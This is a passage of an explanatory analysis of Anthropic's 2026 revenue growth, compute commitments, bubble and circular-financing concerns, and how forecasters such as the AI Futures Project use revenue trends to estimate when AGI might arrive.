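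That is nearly twice what Anthropic and OpenAI now take in, and it covers only the capacity added in 2026. But the two companies don't have to support all of it. Meta uses AI to sell advertising, and the cloud companies rent capacity to many other customers and run their own AI products. It seems that AI revenue can't yet pay for the build-out but would come much closer if it doubled or tripled. It more than quadrupled in the first ten months of 2026, but capital expenditure is rising too.

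Comparisons like this often count the same money twice. If customers pay Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays cloud companies $58 for compute, the firms together report $158 of revenue, but only $100 came from outside the industry. Adding Anthropic's commitments to Amazon's capital expenditure also counts some capacity twice, because Amazon's expenditure includes data centres that Anthropic has committed to pay for. The overlap is large because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell compute to Anthropic and resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

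Circular financing is a related worry. If Amazon invests $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's cloud, Amazon reports $10 billion of sales that no outside customer has paid for. It may also record a gain if Anthropic's valuation rises. According to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, Amazon committed to invest up to $25 billion more, and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud.

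Circular financing can explain only part of Anthropic's business. Including the earlier $8 billion of notes, Amazon's investment would total about $33 billion, or 30% of the $110 billion that Anthropic now owes it for compute. The rest has to come from customers or other investors. In the first nine months of 2026, customers paid Anthropic $33.2 billion, compared with the $18.8 billion it spent on compute. Mowshowitz calculated from the October filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had spent little of its investors' money. Circular financing could become more important if revenue falls behind its compute commitments and Anthropic has to pay its suppliers with money they invested.

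### The case that it is a bubble

The strongest argument that the spending is a bubble is that Anthropic must pay for compute for up to two decades, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, according to *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). As of June, contracts guaranteed about $10.8 billion of future revenue, a little over 1% of the $900.9 billion that Anthropic has since committed to spend. The company has been offering discounts to customers who agree to minimum spending over several years.

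So far, customers have mostly increased their spending. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, according to Rijo, meaning that customers from a year earlier, including those who had left, were together spending about nine times as much. This suggests that existing customers brought in most of the growth. But customers who increased their spending this fast could also cut it quickly, and by June some were complaining about the cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes one as saying that some open-source models were as good "without the price tag".

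Falling prices could hurt Anthropic as much as losing customers. Price cuts and discounts in the third quarter cost it about 3.5% of that quarter's revenue, and four such quarters would erase nearly all of its 15% adjusted margin if nothing else changed. But Kahn reported that the cost of serving customers rose 135% in the first half of 2026 while revenue rose about 1,300%, so Anthropic spent about five-sixths less to serve each dollar of sales than a year earlier. Most of its compute spending goes to developing new models, though, and competition makes that hard to cut.

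The writer Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, argued that Anthropic's projected profit owed much to favourable accounting of compute costs, according to Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 Reconstructed From the Record*. Because accounting choices can move costs from one quarter to another, and the third-quarter accounts are unaudited, a single profitable quarter is weak evidence of a profitable business. Cash flow is harder to improve through accounting choices, and Sacra's *Anthropic* puts cash flow from operations at $6.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026. That figure doesn't include all spending on long-lived equipment, so it doesn't show whether the whole investment will pay off. Zitron's objection doesn't cast doubt on the sales figures, since reported revenue matches the run-rates.

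The suppliers are in a weaker position than Anthropic because many of them build with borrowed money. Blodget wrote in October that CoreWeave and similar companies had borrowed tens of billions of dollars, expecting demand for compute to grow much faster than most forecasts. 虎嗅网 reported that on 14 October CoreWeave's shares fell about 16% and the yield on some of its bonds reached around 15%, after high inflation figures raised fears of further interest-rate rises. Borrowing at such rates makes it hard to build data centres profitably.

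Some of the borrowing is tied to Anthropic. According to Augment Pulse, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic needs lenders to such projects to fund new capacity, and they depend on its payments. In its filing, Anthropic warned that tighter credit could delay, shrink or raise the cost of its suppliers' projects.

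Blodget argues that all bubbles end when supply begins to catch up with demand, and he took Anthropic's slower growth as a sign that this might happen soon. But Anthropic paid far more for short-term compute than a buyer with a long contract would. It would not have had to do so in a market with spare capacity, so compute was still scarce at least through September.

That could change quickly as the data centres now under construction open. If it does, short-term compute should become cheaper than capacity under existing long-term contracts. Anthropic's contracts, which protect it from a shortage, would then commit it to paying above the market price for much of its compute, even if demand for AI kept growing. Rivals with fewer commitments could buy at the lower price and undercut it.

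## What the growth implies for compute forecasts and the arrival of AGI

Some forecasters use Anthropic's revenue to estimate when AGI will arrive. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a small donor-funded group that forecasts AI development, gave a short version of the argument in early 2026.

### Larsen's argument

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years and was about $10 billion at the end of 2025. It may keep growing at that rate.
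2. When AGI arrives, the leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.
3. AGI will therefore arrive between the end of 2026, when the trend reaches $100 billion, and the end of 2028, when it reaches $10 trillion.

Larsen defines AGI as AI whose removal would slow AI research more than removing the humans would, but thinks the argument works for most other reasonable definitions too. The lower limit of $100 billion reflects a judgment that AGI was unlikely in 2026. The upper limit rests on a guess that if one company earned about a tenth of what the world now produces, all AI companies together would probably earn at least half of it, which is hard to imagine without AGI.

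Larsen trusted the second premise more than other ways of predicting when AGI will arrive, such as picking a benchmark score, because revenue reflects what AI does in the real world. The first premise seemed more doubtful to Larsen, who expected growth to slow at some point but could imagine it continuing until AGI.

The table shows when Anthropic would reach each revenue level, starting from $81 billion at the end of October 2026. The lowest growth rate is its annualized pace from August to October.

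| Yearly growth | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| 6× | December 2026 | March 2028 | July 2029 |
| 3× | January 2027 | February 2029 | March 2031 |
| 2.4× | January 2027 | September 2029 | May 2032 |

The early end of Larsen's range hardly depends on the growth rate, but the late end moves by more than three years.

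### Revenue per unit of compute

An AI company's revenue equals its compute multiplied by its revenue per unit of compute. If revenue grows tenfold in a year while compute triples, revenue per unit of compute has to rise about 3.3-fold (10 ÷ 3). Over two such years, it has to rise about 11-fold.

This is the basis of an objection to the first premise, apparently from Larsen's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. Anthropic had grown partly by using a larger share of its compute to serve customers, which it can't do indefinitely. Kokotajlo expected its compute to roughly triple in 2027 and again in 2028, so for revenue growth to continue at its earlier pace, customers would have to pay about three times as much per unit of compute each year. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. When a reader pointed out that the objection had made this look unlikely, Kokotajlo said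 he was surprised but stood by the objection.

Compute spending helps to explain Anthropic's revenue growth. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's compute bill for 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's $16 billion, or about $6.5 billion. Its revenue that year was nearly $4.6 billion, or about $0.70 per dollar of compute. In the first quarter of 2026, it spent around $3 billion on compute and had $4.7 billion in revenue, or about $1.60 per dollar, more than double the 2025 ratio. By the third quarter, the ratio had risen only slightly, to $1.72, while quarterly compute spending had more than tripled. Most of the revenue growth after the first quarter therefore came from buying more compute.

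If compute tripled in 2027 at constant prices, tenfold revenue growth would raise the ratio from $1.72 to about $5.70. A second such year would raise it to about $19.

Patel (2026), in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, describes three ways for revenue to outgrow compute: a larger share of compute used to serve customers, higher margins, or a higher price for compute. The share used to serve customers has limited room to grow. OpenAI spent about a quarter of its compute budget on serving customers in 2024, and Patel thinks the share is now about half or more. It can at most double, and a company that stopped doing research to get there would soon fall behind.

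Higher margins alone probably can't close the gap either. Patel puts Anthropic's margin on serving its Fable model at probably more than 80%, so each dollar spent on compute to serve it brings in at least $5. Multiplying that by 3.3, to about $17, would take a margin of 94%, which Patel finds hard to believe.

The investor Tunguz (2026), in *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory*, quotes an estimate that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt of capacity, against a cost of $10 million to $15 million. The revenue figure can't apply to all of Anthropic's compute. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which at $50 million per megawatt would have brought in $70 billion a year, nearly eight times its run-rate. The figure is more plausible for the part of its compute that serves paying customers.

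The price of compute could rise further. Patel reports that short-term prices were at least 40% above their February low, and that Google was paying SpaceX roughly twice the short-term price for a large block of chips. If AI as good as a human software engineer could run on one Nvidia H100 chip, that chip could rent for more than $250,000 a year at current salaries, about 15 times its rental price when Patel wrote. Patel also notes that predictions of scarcity have often failed because high prices push people to find substitutes, though he thinks chip supply is harder to expand than the supply of most commodities.

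### The labs' share of world compute

Anthropic can also grow by taking a larger share of the compute that already exists. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta probably still brings the total to less than half. Much of the rest probably runs smaller companies' models, open models and systems that recommend posts and advertisements.

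OpenAI's compute was growing about 4× a year and the world's about 3×, so OpenAI's share was rising by about a third each year. If Anthropic and OpenAI together started with 20% of the world's compute and their share kept growing at that rate, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the world's.

Some compute is already moving to the companies that earn the most from it. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. If Anthropic kept growing much faster than OpenAI, even OpenAI might do better by selling compute to Anthropic than by using it itself.

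Total compute supply may also grow more slowly. Patel splits the yearly tripling into three factors: 1.4× from better chips, 1.2× from new factories and 1.8× from AI taking production capacity away from phones and other devices. The last factor runs out when AI uses nearly all the most advanced production lines, which Patel expects to begin by the end of 2027. Without it, supply would grow only about 1.7× a year. A company whose compute grew at that rate would have to multiply its revenue per unit of compute by about six each year to keep its revenue growing tenfold.

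You and Bye describe a feedback loop that works against these limits: better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes AI better still. Anthropic's compute spending rose almost in step with its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which fits the part of the loop where revenue pays for compute. But building new data centres adds a long delay, and the loop depends on suppliers being able to expand.

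Expansion on that scale would soon be very expensive. Epoch AI expects capital expenditure on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading labs use most of the world's compute, growth of 4× a year would require this spending to more than double every year, even as chips get cheaper. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Progress would continue if spending slowed, because even constant spending adds chips every year and researchers can keep improving models on the compute they have.

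You and Bye calculate that six years of tripling would multiply revenue by 729. The research firm Exponential View, which they cite, puts the whole generative AI industry's revenue at nearly $200 billion a year, and 729 times that is about $146 trillion. Either growth slows before then or AI will have transformed the economy, so each further year of tripling makes that transformation more likely.

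### Whether trillions in revenue would require AGI

The lower end of Larsen's second premise is weak. Walmart sells about $700 billion of goods a year and Toyota more than $300 billion, and neither is close to building AGI. Defenders reply that Walmart mostly captures money people would have spent anyway, whereas an AI company has to sell something new. But Anthropic is already close to $100 billion without AGI in Larsen's sense.

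In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and conclude that AI now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Research would therefore slow by about 40% without the AI, but presumably by far more without the researchers.

AI might become a trillion-dollar industry without getting much better. You and Bye consider a scenario in which Anthropic and OpenAI together pass $300 billion a year in revenue by August 2027 and their models then stop improving. They think the industry would still reach a trillion dollars as more people adopted AI.

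The case is stronger at $10 trillion. Anthropic had at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it earned at most about $9,000 a year from each. If its compute quadrupled every year, it would have about 64 million at the end of 2028 and would have to earn about $156,000 a year from each to reach $10 trillion. That is more than half of what Patel thinks a chip could earn by doing a software engineer's job. Even if the world's AI compute grew 3× a year and Anthropic had all of it by then, it would earn only about $4 trillion at $9,000 per chip.

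Critics suggest that AI much like today's could reach $10 trillion in revenue by spreading through the economy for another decade. By one rough estimate, the world already spends about that much on engineering, medical, legal and similar expertise. An AI that excelled at some of this work but was poor at writing comedy, doing research or repairing pipes could earn much of that money, especially if it had little competition. One defender of Larsen's argument accepted this and limited the claim to the next few years. Reaching $10 trillion by 2029 would leave too little time to build products around mediocre AI and reorganise industries, so the AI would have to replace skilled workers directly.

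With that change, the speed of the growth matters as much as the amount. Revenue of $10 trillion would be strong evidence of AGI if it came in 2028, but much weaker evidence if it came in 2036. Larsen's guess that the whole industry earns five to ten times as much as Anthropic is also too high on present figures. In August it earned about three times as much. At that ratio, if one company earned $10 trillion, the industry would earn about a quarter of current world output.

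### The growing puppy

Another critic called the argument circular and compared it to concluding that a puppy must be a mutant. The reasoning is that the puppy has doubled in size in a few weeks, so on this trend it will outgrow Clifford, the giant red dog of children's books, and only a mutant could grow that big.

If $10 trillion of revenue by 2028 is possible only with AGI, it can't be more likely than AGI by 2028. Someone who thinks AGI is 20 years away will therefore expect the revenue trend to break, and would need evidence about what AI can do, rather than an extrapolation of the trend, to change their mind.

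The first reply was that people know puppies stop growing because they have seen many other dogs, while AI could in principle do all the work in the economy. The critic agreed but said this is an argument about AI's abilities and should be made as one. Someone else suggested dropping the word AGI and claiming instead that Claude will take over large parts of the economy within a few years if revenue keeps growing at its current rate. This removes the circularity but leaves the first premise unsupported.

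The growth so far is still evidence, because it could have turned out differently. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published at the end of December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that AI revenue growth of 4× or more in 2026 would point to earlier AGI, and growth of 2× or less to later AGI. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI has already more than quadrupled this year.

How much Anthropic's revenue growth should change someone's AGI forecast depends on how much more likely that growth is if AGI is near than if it is far off. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks growth this fast is three times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Their odds become 3 to 4, a chance of about 43%. If they instead think coding agents would have sold almost as well either way, the ratio is close to 1 and their estimate hardly changes. People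 disagree mostly about that ratio, and the revenue figures can't settle it.

### How forecasters use revenue

The AI Futures Project has used revenue in its forecasts but has never relied mainly on it. In December 2025, its researchers extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI companies from about $20 billion, growing 4.1× a year, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI now earn $131 billion after a record year for revenue, and starting from that figure instead moves the date only about six months earlier, to the middle of 2031.

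They gave limited weight to forecasting AGI by extrapolating revenue, because revenue trends often change and nobody knows what level of revenue corresponds to AGI. Eli Lifland thought this method gave much weaker evidence than their main model, which extrapolated AI performance on coding tasks. Lifland noted that fast-growing companies usually slow down, and that the result depends on whether one uses OpenAI's revenue or Nvidia's. Kokotajlo broadly agreed but thought the two methods were closer in strength, and preferred to combine them.

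In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved its forecasts of full coding automation about a year and a half earlier. The group defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update mentioned Anthropic's tenfold growth and the $2.5 billion annualized revenue of Claude Code, but most of the change came from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete.

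A reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked for end-of-year revenue forecasts. The researchers replied that straight-line trends gave $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI. They found this hard to believe because Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI, so it would have to cut back on research or earn much higher margins.

For Anthropic, the trend was a better guide than the doubts about it, since the company is on course to finish the year near $100 billion. Those who doubted the trend gave too little weight to the chance that Anthropic would pay a premium for extra compute. OpenAI was at about $50 billion in late November and would have to grow by 20% in December to reach $60 billion.

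Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made revenue a formal part of their model in August. They relate the revenue of the leading AI company to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many AI benchmarks. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points:

revenue = current revenue × 10^(rise in ECI ÷ 15)

The forecasters then guess what revenue the leading company would have when coding is fully automated, and the model calculates when AI will be capable enough to earn it. Because revenue depends on capability rather than the date, the forecast changes if data-centre construction slows or AI speeds up research. The index is rising by about 15 points a year, which would give tenfold annual revenue growth. The AI Futures Project instead assumes 5× to 7×, because it expects a slowdown and the formula leaves out margins and the share of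 compute that serves customers.

The model combines this revenue-based method with two others, one based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three gave similar dates. The forecasters put most weight on the speed-up because it is clearer how large a speed-up would amount to full automation than how much revenue would. Their final medians still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland, with Halstead's at January 2029.

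Readers of the AI Futures Project blog raised two objections to the revenue method. Competition between labs could hold revenue down while capability kept rising, and corporate trials or money from suppliers could push revenue up without any gain in capability. The third-quarter price cuts are an example of the first problem, because they reduced Anthropic's revenue although its models hadn't become less capable.

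By November the group had more direct evidence, METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues then forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected such AI sooner than anyone else in the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. None of the methods listed in the November update extrapolates revenue.
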